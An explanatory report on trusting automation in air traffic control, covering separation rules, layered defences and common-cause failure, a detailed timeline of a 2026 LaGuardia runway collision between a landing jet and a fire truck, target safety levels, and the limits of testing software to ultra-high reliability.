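# Can automated systems be trusted to coordinate air traffic and other safety-critical work?

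## What do air traffic controllers coordinate, and what would it mean to trust a machine with it?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, in the air and on the ground, and keeps traffic moving in good order. Controllers track each aircraft, predict where it will be in a few minutes, and tell its pilots, mostly by radio, which way to turn, what height to hold and when to land. Software already draws the picture on the controller's screen, warns of aircraft on converging paths and suggests a landing order. Proposals to automate more of the job raise the question of whether to trust software with it.

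### One flight and its controllers

Hours before an airliner leaves one large American airport for another, flow managers compare the number of planned flights with the number that the runways and airspace can take. If they expect thunderstorms near the destination, they may hold the airliner at its gate or send it by a longer route, so that no part of the airspace fills up. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divided this work, called flow management, into three stages in the global operational concept that it put to a conference in 2003: planning around schedules and seasons, matching staff and routes to the forecast demand, and adjusting times and routes on the day.

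When the airliner is ready, a ground controller in the airport tower directs it to the runway, and a local controller in the same tower clears it for take-off. Tower controllers have some displays but mostly look out of the window, as an aerospace engineer who led a National Academies study of controller staffing explained for CNN in the winter of 2023–24. After take-off, the tower passes the flight to an approach control facility, which also handles departures despite its name. Controllers there work at large displays in a dark room. They guide the airliner as it climbs, then hand it to an en route centre, which handles the higher, faster traffic between airports. As the flight nears its destination, the en route centre passes it back down to approach control, which lines it up with the runway, and the tower clears it to land.

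Approach and en route facilities divide their airspace into sectors, and the controller at each display manages all the traffic in one sector. Sectors range from a few cubic miles around the landing queue of a busy airport to more than 30,000 cubic miles where few aircraft fly. When a sector gets busy, a second or third controller joins in, or the facility splits the sector in two and opens another display. The airliner crosses several sectors. At each boundary, the first controller offers the flight to the next, who accepts it, and the pilots change to the new controller's radio frequency. This is called a handover, or "handoff" in American usage.

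Inside the sector, the controller directs aircraft by issuing clearances, which are permissions or instructions, such as to descend to 24,000 feet. The pilots repeat each clearance, and the controller listens to this readback for errors. If the pilots read back 25,000 feet, the controller corrects them. The readback takes a few seconds each time and works only if the controller really listens, but it gives the controller one chance to catch a misheard number before the pilots act on it.

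### How far apart is far enough?

Controllers use these clearances to maintain separation, the minimum distance they must keep between aircraft. Two aircraft need only horizontal or vertical separation at any moment, so they can fly at the same height if they are far enough apart horizontally, and one can cross over the other if they are far enough apart vertically.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the American air traffic system and writes its rules. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the controllers' rulebook, usually requires aircraft to stay at least 3 nautical miles apart horizontally near airports and 5 miles apart en route (10 miles at or above about 60,000 feet). On final approach the minimum can fall to 2.5 miles if, among other conditions, landing aircraft take an average of 50 seconds or less to clear the runway. Wake turbulence, the rough air behind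 a large aircraft, can increase the minimum. For example, a small aircraft following one in the "super" class on approach may need 8 miles. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires 1,000 feet of vertical separation up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, the 1,000-foot minimum applies only to eligible aircraft. The FAA's *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* explains that it is allowed there because the extra cruising heights save fuel, let more aircraft through a sector and reduce controllers' workload.

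The minimum horizontal separation depends largely on how well the controller's equipment tracks aircraft. With a single conventional radar near an airport, the minimum is 3 miles for aircraft within 40 miles of the antenna and 5 miles beyond that. In what the FAA calls fusion mode, software combines data from several sensors into one symbol per aircraft. Controllers may then use 3 miles, but must return to 5 if a particular flag appears beside an aircraft on the display.

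Separation rules also replace some of the direct coordination between controllers. If two neighbouring en route controllers have not discussed a pair of aircraft, the FAA requires each to keep their own aircraft at least 2.5 miles from the shared boundary. This keeps the two aircraft at least 5 miles apart without either controller needing to know what the other is doing.

### Hours, minutes and seconds

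ICAO's concept divides the work of preventing collisions into three layers: strategic conflict management, which includes flow management; separation provision, in which controllers keep aircraft apart; and collision avoidance. As a rule of thumb, the layers operate on timescales of hours, minutes and seconds respectively. But ICAO defines them by function, not time, and recognizes that the boundaries between them aren't sharp, since a route change halfway through a long flight can still be strategic.

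An error in flow management usually causes delay and wastes fuel. If planners expect a storm that never arrives, flights wait at their gates unnecessarily, but there are hours in which to release them. If planners miss a storm that does arrive, a sector gets more traffic than its controller can comfortably handle, but the facility still has time to split the sector or hold departures on the ground. ICAO treats such errors as unavoidable, because nobody can predict the weather precisely or model how one decision will affect the whole flow of traffic. The first layer exists to reduce the need for the second, so a bad plan also gives controllers more conflicts to solve.

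At the next layer, there is less time to correct a mistake. Two airliners flying straight towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. If the controller notices them when they are 80 miles apart, there are about 4 minutes and 40 seconds left before they come within 5 miles of each other, and 5 minutes before they collide. That is plenty of time to turn one of them, check the readback, watch the turn begin and try again if it does not. If the controller notices only when they lose separation at 5 miles, 19 seconds remain before they collide. Head-on is the worst geometry, and an aircraft overtaking another that is 20 knots slower would take 15 minutes to close the same 5 miles. But a system that separates aircraft has to handle head-on conflicts too.

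A separation error therefore reduces the safety margin first and kills people only if nothing else intervenes. In the last seconds, collision avoidance intervenes, chiefly through TCAS, onboard equipment that works independently of the controller. An error in collision avoidance can destroy both aircraft, and there is no further layer to correct it.

ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a paper by the agency's secretariat for a conference that year, states that separation must reach its required level of safety without counting on this last layer. Collision avoidance systems, in turn, must not depend on the components that provide separation. So the maker of a program that separates aircraft could not excuse the conflicts it missed by saying that TCAS would probably catch them. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, cautioned the same conference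 that designers must respect the different nature of the layers.

### Which part of the work does the machine do?

"Automation" can mean anything from a better screen to a computer that gives orders to pilots. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four stages that a designer can each automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out.

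Air traffic control has tools at all four stages. At the first, the FAA's en route computer system merges radar, position reports broadcast by aircraft, weather and flight plans into one display. At the second, conflict alert uses the tracks to detect that two aircraft are about to come too close and warns the controller, who decides what to do. At the third, sequencing tools suggest an order for arriving aircraft. At the fourth, data link sends messages to the cockpit without speech, so a controller can accept a clearance suggested by the computer and transmit it with a single input.

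The third stage needs finer divisions, since a computer can choose an action while leaving a person more or less control. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) uses a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. The council warns that the levels are qualitative, so level 8 does not mean twice as much automation as level 4.

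The council concludes that tasks with more uncertain consequences should have lower levels of automation. If software hands a flight over to the next controller, the result is easy to predict and little can go wrong, but if it sends a clearance to an aircraft, the pilots may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The advice is old, but better computers do not remove the reason for it, because the uncertainty comes largely from the cockpit and the weather.

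ICAO's account of separation includes an extra step, monitoring, that the four stages can hide. The separator (ICAO's word for whoever is responsible for keeping a given aircraft clear of a given hazard) detects the conflict, works out a solution, communicates it, and monitors whether the aircraft does as intended. If software took over the first three steps, a person might well keep the monitoring. That division of labour would be awkward, because the National Research Council lists watching for rare, unexpected events among the things controllers do badly.

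### What does "trust" mean here?

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust in people and machines, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude: a person expects another person or a machine to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. A controller trusts conflict alert if she feels confident that it will catch any pair of aircraft she has missed.

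The system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves her confidence, which doesn't depend on whether controllers like it. For conflict alert, the measures would include the share of real conflicts it catches, how early it warns and how often it gives false alarms.

Reliance is behaviour. A controller relies on conflict alert if she stops checking a quiet corner of her screen because the alert covers it. People tend to rely on what they trust, but trust and reliance don't always go together. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. A controller might also think little of a sequencing tool but follow it anyway because she is too busy to work out her own order. A conference paper, *Trust Us*, adds a step between trust and reliance, in which a person weighs their trust against the risk they perceive to arrive at a willingness to rely.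 On this account, a controller could sensibly let a program hand over flights but not send clearances, even though her opinion of it is the same in both cases.

Institutional trust is an organisation's reliance on a system, fixed in its rules, staffing, budgets and approvals. For example, the FAA wrote its reliance on the combined sensor picture into the rulebook when it set the 3-mile minimum in fusion mode, and traffic can flow more densely as a result. A controller who privately doubts the picture still has to handle that denser traffic. "Trust" is a little misleading here, because it need not describe anybody's feelings. (Lee and See also discuss trust in institutions, but they mean a person's general confidence in organisations.) Institutional trust is much harder to withdraw than a controller's own. She can start checking that corner of the screen again this afternoon, whereas an agency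 that has cut its staffing because it relies on a tool has to recruit and train people before it can manage without the tool.

### Trusted to do what, how far ahead, and with what to fall back on?

Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. They add that trust should follow the capabilities of particular functions and modes, not just the system as a whole, and should change when circumstances change what the system can do. If they are right, a single judgment about whether to trust an "automated air traffic system" will be wrong about some part of it.

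Whether a program is accurate enough to trust depends on what it is used for and how far ahead it predicts. Suppose a program predicts where aircraft will be in 20 minutes, and its predictions are typically off by 4 miles, which is half a minute of flying at 480 knots. A flow manager who wants to know how many aircraft will reach a sector in the next quarter of an hour would hardly notice the error. A controller who wants to know whether two aircraft will pass at least 5 miles apart would find the prediction close to useless, because the error is nearly as large as the minimum separation.

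The fallback, the reduced way of working that takes over when the normal system fails, can also change the answer. If the flag appears on the fusion display, the minimum goes from 3 miles to 5, and two aircraft that were legally spaced at 3.5 miles are suddenly too close, although neither pilot has made a mistake. ICAO's secretariat foresaw that when a component fails and the required distance grows, aircraft are already flying inside the new minimum, and collision avoidance has to protect them until the controller has moved them apart. The controller might do that quickly with four aircraft in the sector but might not with twenty, even though the failure is the same.

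Someone must also be available to take over. ICAO requires that the separator be clearly identified before separation begins. The separator may delegate the role temporarily, but the condition that ends the delegation and the party who then takes back responsibility must both be known. By that standard, "a human will supervise" is not yet a fallback, because it doesn't specify which human will take over, when, or whether that person will already know where the aircraft are.

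The engineer who wrote for CNN is sceptical about handing over the whole job because some situations aren't covered by any procedure. In one example, a pilot cannot tell from the cockpit whether the landing gear is down. The controller has the aircraft fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels, calls out the fire trucks as a precaution and brings the aircraft round to land. The engineer argues that technology can carry out only the functions its designers planned for, and that AI is weak at this sort of improvisation. That judgement about AI dates from the start of 2024 and now deserves less weight than the description of the work. Even if the engineer is right, the example counts against removing the controller from the tower, and has little bearing on whether software could keep ordinary cruising traffic 5 miles apart, looking ten minutes ahead, while a controller who is already following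 the traffic stands ready to take over.

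## How do layers of human, procedural and technical checks prevent collisions, and how do they fail together?

A controller's mistake seldom leads to a collision, because other people and machines can usually catch it first. The British psychologist James Reason compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as a rule, an alarm or a second person checking, and each has holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they all line up by chance. Reason also divided the holes into two kinds. Active failures are errors or violations by the people doing the work. Latent failures, which may do no harm for years, are problems such as poor decisions or equipment flaws that *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* attributes to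 managers and designers.

### Between a mistake and a collision

Suppose an en route controller clears an airliner to descend to 24,000 feet, having forgotten that another is cruising at that height nearby. She may notice the conflict on her next scan of the display. If the sector is busy enough to have a second controller, he may notice it too. He can catch something she has forgotten, but they both rely on the same display, so neither will see an aircraft that is missing from it.

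The readback won't help, because it only confirms that the pilots heard what the controller said. She said "24,000" by mistake, and they repeat it correctly.

The pilots may have heard the other crew report its height on the same frequency, and they can question the clearance. But they hear only parts of the radio traffic, and they are also busy flying the aircraft.

Conflict alert suits this case better, because it relies on the tracks of both aircraft rather than anyone's memory. But it can compare only the aircraft it tracks, and it warns the same controller who made the mistake. She has to believe the warning, which is harder if most are false. Then she has to find a solution and transmit it on a radio channel that only one person can use at a time.

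TCAS instructs pilots directly, without going through the controller. It depends on pilots following its instructions and on the other aircraft having a working transponder, a device that transmits an aircraft's identity and height when another system queries it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

On a runway there are fewer checks and much less time. TCAS gives no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground and does not detect fire trucks. Pilots can still abandon a landing and climb away (a go-around) if they learn of a hazard early enough. One crew went around at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 7 October 2026. According to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*, a business jet reportedly took off without clearance while the crew's regional jet was approaching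 an intersecting runway, and the two jets came within about 1,000 feet of each other.

The FAA has added two automatic checks at some large airports. One is ASDE-X, a surveillance system that combines radar with transponder signals to show controllers the aircraft and vehicles on the ground, and sounds an alert in the tower if it predicts a conflict. The other is a set of runway entrance lights, embedded in the taxiway surface, that turn red when an aircraft is about to land or is moving fast along the runway. The FAA's *Runway Status Lights* explains that they need no input from controllers, who may not be able to see them. The lights warn the driver or pilot who is about to enter the runway directly, so they can work even if the controller never notices the mistake, as long as the driver or pilot stops.

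### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose three layers of checks each miss 1 in 100 of a controller's mistakes. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same mistake in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of cases, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's misses come from a common cause, a single fault or condition that defeats all three layers at once. That cause accounts for 5% of 1% of cases, which is 5 in 10,000. The other 95% of misses are still independent, and they coincide in fewer than one case in a million. The total is therefore about 5 in 10,000, some 500 times worse than the independent estimate. In symbols, if *q* is the miss rate of each layer and *β* is the shared fraction, the layers fail together with probability

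*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)³

and with these numbers nearly all of it comes from the first term.

Improving each layer therefore helps less than it seems to. If each layer missed only 1 mistake in 1,000, the risk calculated by assuming independent layers would fall a thousandfold, but with the same 5% of misses shared, the actual risk would fall only tenfold. A fourth layer with the same shared weakness would add almost nothing. Halving the shared fraction would halve the risk, even if no single layer became more reliable.

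Layers can fail together even if they share no component. Suppose each of three layers misses 0.7% of mistakes on ordinary nights and 30% on bad nights, and 1% of nights are bad. Each layer's average miss rate is about 1%, so treating the layers as independent gives a joint failure rate of about one in a million. But on a bad night, all three miss the same mistake 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), which brings the joint failure rate over the whole year to about 2.7 in 10,000. That is about 270 times the independent estimate, even if the layers fail independently of one another within any given night.

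These percentages are invented. The real ones are hard to measure because joint failures are rare, but an engineer who multiplies the average miss rates together is in effect assuming that there are no nights when several checks become less reliable at once.

### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

On the night of 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck crossing the runway. The collision killed both pilots, and 39 people went to hospital, six with serious injuries. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, gives a timeline based on radio recordings, flight data, tracking data and video.

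About six minutes earlier, another airliner had declared an emergency near one of the terminals. Its crew had already abandoned two take-offs, and there was a strong odour in the cabin. Six fire and rescue vehicles and a police vehicle set out to meet it on a route that crossed runway 4. The tower had two controllers. The ground controller, who was also in charge of the shift, was coordinating the emergency, so the local controller, who was responsible for the runways, was giving instructions on both controllers' radio frequencies.

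The distances below are from the jet to the point where the taxiway crosses the runway. The collision happened at about 23:37:24.

| Time | Seconds left | The jet | The tower and the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 | On approach, about 1,900 ft up | The local controller clears the jet to land |
| 23:35:47 | 97 | 3.7 nautical miles away | Truck 7, the intended lead vehicle, calls the tower, but another transmission blocks the call |
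| 23:36:21 | 63 | 2.3 miles | Truck 7 calls again, then arranges for Truck 1 to do the talking |
| 23:36:44 | 40 | 1.5 miles | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 23:36:51 | 33 | 1.2 miles | The runway entrance lights turn red; Truck 1 is standing about 460 ft from the runway |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | 4,400 ft away, 130 ft up | The controller clears "Truck 1 and company" to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 17 | 3,700 ft away | Truck 1 reads back the clearance and starts moving |
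| 23:37:12 | 12 | 2,550 ft away, 30 ft up | The controller gives another aeroplane a taxi instruction, then immediately tells Truck 1 to stop; it keeps accelerating |
| 23:37:17 | 7 | Main wheels touch down, 1,450 ft away | Truck 1 crosses the line where it should hold, at about 24 mph |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | Brakes and reverse thrust | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again; it is just over 100 ft from the runway, at about 29 mph |
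| 23:37:21 | 3 | Still braking | The red lights go out |
| 23:37:22 | 2 | 400 ft away | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 mph |

Some press accounts differ from the NTSB's. CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message* puts the crossing clearance at 23:36:55, apparently because the NTSB lists the whole radio exchange under its start time. CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* puts the jet half a mile from the runway at the time of the clearance, while the NTSB puts it a quarter of a mile away.

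The controller probably made the first call to stop a little after 23:37:12, because he or she spoke to another aeroplane first. AVweb reported that the lead investigator told an NTSB briefing the call came nine seconds before the cockpit recording ended. If the recording ended at the collision, the call came at about 23:37:15.

### What each check did that night

The local controller had cleared the jet to land less than two minutes before clearing the truck across its path. The NTSB has not explained the lapse. AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cautioned against blaming distraction and pointed to the heavy workload. Because of delays, there were more than twice as many flights after 10 p.m. as scheduled.

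Truck 1's crew heard the clearance correctly and read it back accurately, but the readback didn't reveal that the clearance itself was a mistake, just as it wouldn't in the example of the forgotten airliner. The jet's cockpit voice recorder picked up the exchange on the same frequency, so in principle the pilots could have caught the mistake. They were 130 feet up at night, seconds from touchdown, and the preliminary report doesn't establish whether they noticed.

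The firefighter who operated Truck 1's water turret told investigators that he heard the first "stop stop stop" but didn't know whom it was for. He understood when he heard "Truck 1", but by then they had entered the runway. When the controller began the second call, which named the truck, it was moving at about 43 feet a second and was a little over two seconds from the runway's edge. The driver of Truck 7 also saw the jet and called "stop stop stop" on the radio. The vehicles behind Truck 1 never started across the runway.

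ASDE-X gave no alert. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so the system had to follow them by radar alone. They were standing close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating. The display showed only two targets for the seven vehicles, and the software could not establish a reliable enough track for Truck 1 to compare with the jet's. Nothing in the preliminary report suggests that the equipment was broken, and technicians had done the weekly maintenance the day before.

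An alert might not have saved the pilots. If it had sounded when the truck started moving, at 23:37:07, it would have come about eight seconds before the controller's first call to stop. That would have been enough time to stop a truck that had barely started rolling, but only if the controller reacted at once and the crew knew the call was for them. Homendy said investigators had more work to do on this question.

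The runway entrance lights worked, coming on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck and staying red while it crossed the hold line. The FAA's *Runway Status Lights Vehicle Operator Reference Guide* instructs drivers to stay behind the red lights, even with a clearance, and to tell the tower why they are waiting. The NTSB hasn't yet said why the truck kept going.

The lights then went out about three seconds before the collision, as the FAA designed them to. They turn off at each crossing two to three seconds before the aircraft gets there, so that controllers can move waiting traffic without delay. This is safe enough if the waiting vehicle is stopped at the hold line, because the aircraft will have passed before the vehicle reaches the runway. But Truck 1 was already at the runway's edge, moving at about 30 mph. The early switch-off can't explain why the truck was there, since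 it had crossed the hold line four seconds earlier, while the lights were still red.

The FAA calls the lights an independent safety enhancement, and they do work independently of the controller. But at LaGuardia they get their data from ASDE-X, the same system that should have sounded the alert. The lights still worked that night because they required only the jet's track, while the alert also required the truck's. If ASDE-X had lost the jet's track, both would have failed.

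### One emergency, several holes

"We rarely, if ever, investigate a major accident where it was one failure," Homendy said. At LaGuardia, several of the failures seem to trace back to one event, an emergency at the terminal caused by an odour in a cabin. It occupied the ground controller, which left the local controller with two frequencies. It also led a convoy to cross an active runway, and the radar could not tell the vehicles apart because they were travelling together. The second controller and the radar software shared no component, yet the emergency weakened both. This was a bad night in the sense of the arithmetic above, and the picture of holes that open and close at random doesn't fit it well.

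That is a reading of the timeline, not an official finding. The preliminary report gives no probable cause, and in October 2026 AVweb described the investigation as ongoing. Staffing may have mattered more than the report suggested. The NTSB found that two controllers were on duty, as scheduled for that shift, and AP noted that two has been the overnight minimum since 2018. But in August CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision* cited an unnamed government source who said that two other controllers had gone home early that night. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that the FAA wanted to dismiss them.

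The missing transponders are an example of a latent failure, and the FAA had known about the gap. Ten months before the collision, the FAA's *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters (VMATs)* (2025) urged airports to fit vehicles with them and noted that federal money was available, but this was only advice. Of the 35 airports with ASDE-X, 26 told a reporter that they used at least some transponders, according to CBS News' *LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles*. Denver had used them for 13 years. A retired FAA engineer who had helped install ASDE-X told CBS that the obstacle was money.

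In May 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that it would spend $16.5 million to equip its roughly 1,900 airport vehicles with transponders, or about $8,700 each. At that price, equipping LaGuardia's convoy would have cost only about $61,000. The agency encourages airports to equip their own vehicles but still does not require it. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety* (Walsh, 2026) reported in August on a bill that would direct the FAA to review vehicle operations, driver training and technology. Training belongs in that review because transponders would fix the alert but would not make a driver stop at a red light.

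### Are such accidents bound to happen?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a small local fault grew into a crisis while the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Perrow thought extra safety devices might not help, because each one adds complexity.

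*Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on field research in the FAA's air traffic control system, on Navy aircraft carriers and in a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. All three ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology, yet were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted. Researchers in this tradition call them high-reliability organisations, and attribute their reliability to technical skill, stable procedures, a real priority for safety and close attention to small problems. They also saw redundancy among people in air traffic control, where supervisors and colleagues help to watch over the controllers handling peak traffic.

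There is no single way to run a safety-critical organization well, however. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that air traffic control and electrical utilities stress long training, careful selection, stable teams and accumulated experience. Navy carriers also perform very well, even though their crews are young and half their officers leave every year.

Perrow's theory fits the last 20 seconds at LaGuardia, which were about as tightly coupled as air traffic control gets. It fits en route control less well, because the separation rules there can leave minutes to notice and correct a mistake, as the example of the two head-on airliners showed. What happened at LaGuardia was also not very mysterious. Merging radar returns are an unplanned interaction of the sort Perrow had in mind, but the FAA already recommended the remedy, and everyone at an airport understands the danger of a truck crossing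 in front of a landing jet.

The research on high reliability picked organisations with excellent records and then looked for what they had in common, so it can't show that other organisations with the same habits avoid accidents too. A long clean record is also what we would see if the layers did fail together, but only rarely. The habits are also expensive. IFATCA (2025) lists auditing, testing, training, monitoring, and redundancy in systems and staffing among the costs of high reliability, and warns that they conflict with pressure to cut costs. More recently, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* has reported a gap between the theory and actual practice in air traffic control. At 23:37 on 22 March, one of two controllers was occupied by an emergency, and nobody was free to check the other's work.

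### What people add to the procedures

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, known for her study of the *Challenger* disaster, spent long periods watching controllers at four facilities in New England. In *Dead Reckoning* (2021) she argues that rules and equipment never quite fit the traffic, and that controllers compensate. They anticipate where trouble will develop, adjust to one another without discussing it, and improvise repairs when a new device or procedure causes problems its designers didn't foresee. They learn much of this skill on the job and would struggle to write it down.

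Some of this human adaptation was visible at LaGuardia. The controller spotted the mistake within about 11 seconds, without help from the alert, and the driver of Truck 7 called out a warning when she saw the jet. But the local controller was also adapting by working both frequencies, which left one person doing the work of two, although it kept traffic moving while the ground controller handled the emergency. People who cope well can keep a system running with less spare capacity than it needs, and their managers may not find out how little is left.

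Software in the local controller's place would still have had a record that the jet was cleared to land, and a simple rule against clearing anyone to cross in front of a landing aircraft would have prevented this collision. But the controller knew about the convoy from its crew's radio call, while ASDE-X displayed two targets. Software that relied on ASDE-X would have had the same blind spot as the alert that was supposed to check it. To keep the two checks independent, designers would have to give the software another source of information about the trucks, such as the ability to interpret what their drivers said.

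## How reliable must automated coordination be, and can testing show it?

Regulators set a target level of safety for air traffic control, which is the highest accident rate they will accept. This rate is so low that a program could have a much higher one and still run for years without an accident. Whoever approves the program therefore needs other evidence that it meets the target, and since the early 1990s, specialists in software reliability have argued that testing alone can't provide it.

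### Where the targets come from

In *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, set a target for air traffic management (ATM) of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per commercial flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. The target counts only accidents to which ATM contributed directly, meaning that they would not have happened without some ATM event. The clearance that sent a fire truck across the runway at LaGuardia would probably count as such an event. An airspace with 10 million commercial flight hours a year would meet the target if it had one accident of this kind every six or seven years.

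The number comes from the record of human controllers. EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) explains that the organisation started with the accidents of 1988 to 1999 and took 2% as the share to which air traffic management contributed directly. It then required that the yearly number of these accidents not rise with traffic, and divided that number by the flight hours expected in 2015. If traffic grows by 4.7% a year, the highest of the three forecasts EUROCONTROL was using in 2003, it doubles in about 15 years, so the accident rate has to halve to keep the number of accidents constant.

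A separate target applies between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft may fly 1,000 feet apart vertically. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2007) used it to assess the plan to introduce this spacing in Africa and the Indian Ocean. The total risk from loss of vertical separation had to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, and the technical risk, from aircraft that fail to hold their height accurately, below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The total also includes what ICAO calls operational risk, which comes from human errors such as entering the airspace at the wrong height.

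These targets are not fully consistent with one another. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, draft EUROCONTROL guidance, notes that ICAO's target for en route collisions covers more than the traditional air traffic management causes. It finds many gaps and inconsistencies when runway collisions and other phases of flight are included.

### How much of the target does one function get?

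The 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ has to cover everything that air traffic management does, including the work of people, so no single program can use all of it. EUROCONTROL did not prescribe how to divide it, but its guidance includes *Example of TLS Apportionment Method*, which works through the division for an imaginary en route centre. (TLS is the target level of safety.)

The example allocates 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour to vertical separation and the remaining 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ to horizontal separation. The first figure is half of ICAO's 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour, because one collision counts as two accidents. The limit on technical risk is the same number but is unrelated.

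The example then identifies seven hazards in the vertical dimension and gives each an equal share. One is the complete loss of the vertical separation function, so that nobody and nothing is assigning safe heights. That alone does not cause a collision. Horizontal separation has to fail as well, which the example assumes will happen 20% of the time, and another aircraft has to be in the same place horizontally, which is a matter of luck and has a probability of 1 in 1,000. So 2 in 10,000 losses of the function would end in a collision. If *f* is how often the function may be lost, then

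7 × *f* × (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

and *f* is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, or once in 560,000 hours. This is more than 100 times the accident rate allowed for the whole service. The calculation gives no credit for TCAS, in keeping with ICAO policy, or for conflict alert, which might fail from the same cause.

Another hazard, an aircraft wrongly shown as approved for the 1,000-foot minimum, may happen nearly 200 times as often again. Most of its estimated risk comes from the extra work for the controller who discovers the mistake and has to give the aircraft more room. That estimate depends on an assumed one-in-a-million chance that the extra work leads to a collision.

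All of these allowances depend on the assumptions behind them. If one program handled both horizontal and vertical separation, and a software crash disabled both, the 20% would become 100% and the allowance would fall to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. The allowances also depend on the number of hazards. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, a joint scheme by several air navigation service providers, assumes 100 for each air traffic unit. Splitting EUROCONTROL's target evenly among them would allow each hazard only 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ accidents per flight hour.

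### How long would the test take?

If failures occur at random at a constant rate *p* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*pt*). Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* need a test long enough that a program failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

e^(−*pt*) = 0.05, so *t* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

One hour of testing in a busy sector yields several flight hours, because the program handles several aircraft at once. The table assumes 15 aircraft per sector, the normal load in EUROCONTROL's example, day and night.

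| What the testers want to show | Rate per flight hour | Failure-free flight hours needed | Time with 1 sector | Time with 100 sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter target, common for aircraft systems | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 22,800 years | 228 years |
| EUROCONTROL's target for the whole service | 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ | 193 million | 1,470 years | 15 years |
| Loss of vertical separation, if horizontal separation always fails with it | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 million | 64 years | 8 months |
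| Loss of vertical separation, if horizontal separation usually survives | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 million | 13 years | 7 weeks |

The bottom two rows look manageable, but a single failure during the test raises the requirement from about 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*. If the programmers fix the fault, the earlier hours tested a different program, and the fix may have introduced a worse fault. In a shadow trial, the program receives live data but nobody carries out its decisions, so somebody has to judge whether each decision would have been safe. A misjudged failure is easy to miss when failures should come once in half a million hours.

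Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different method. They conclude that an observer with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again before it fails. To have even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing, the observer would therefore need to have already seen it do so. They mention that the FAA's Advanced Automation System, an air traffic control project of the time, allowed one of its key computer systems no more than 3 seconds of downtime a year.

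### Can debugging or faster computers close the gap?

Software usually improves during testing because programmers fix the faults they find. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli asked whether testers could use this trend to predict very low failure rates without waiting to observe them. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. They then extended the trend to the level required of a flight control computer, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. To reach that level, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program at normal speed.

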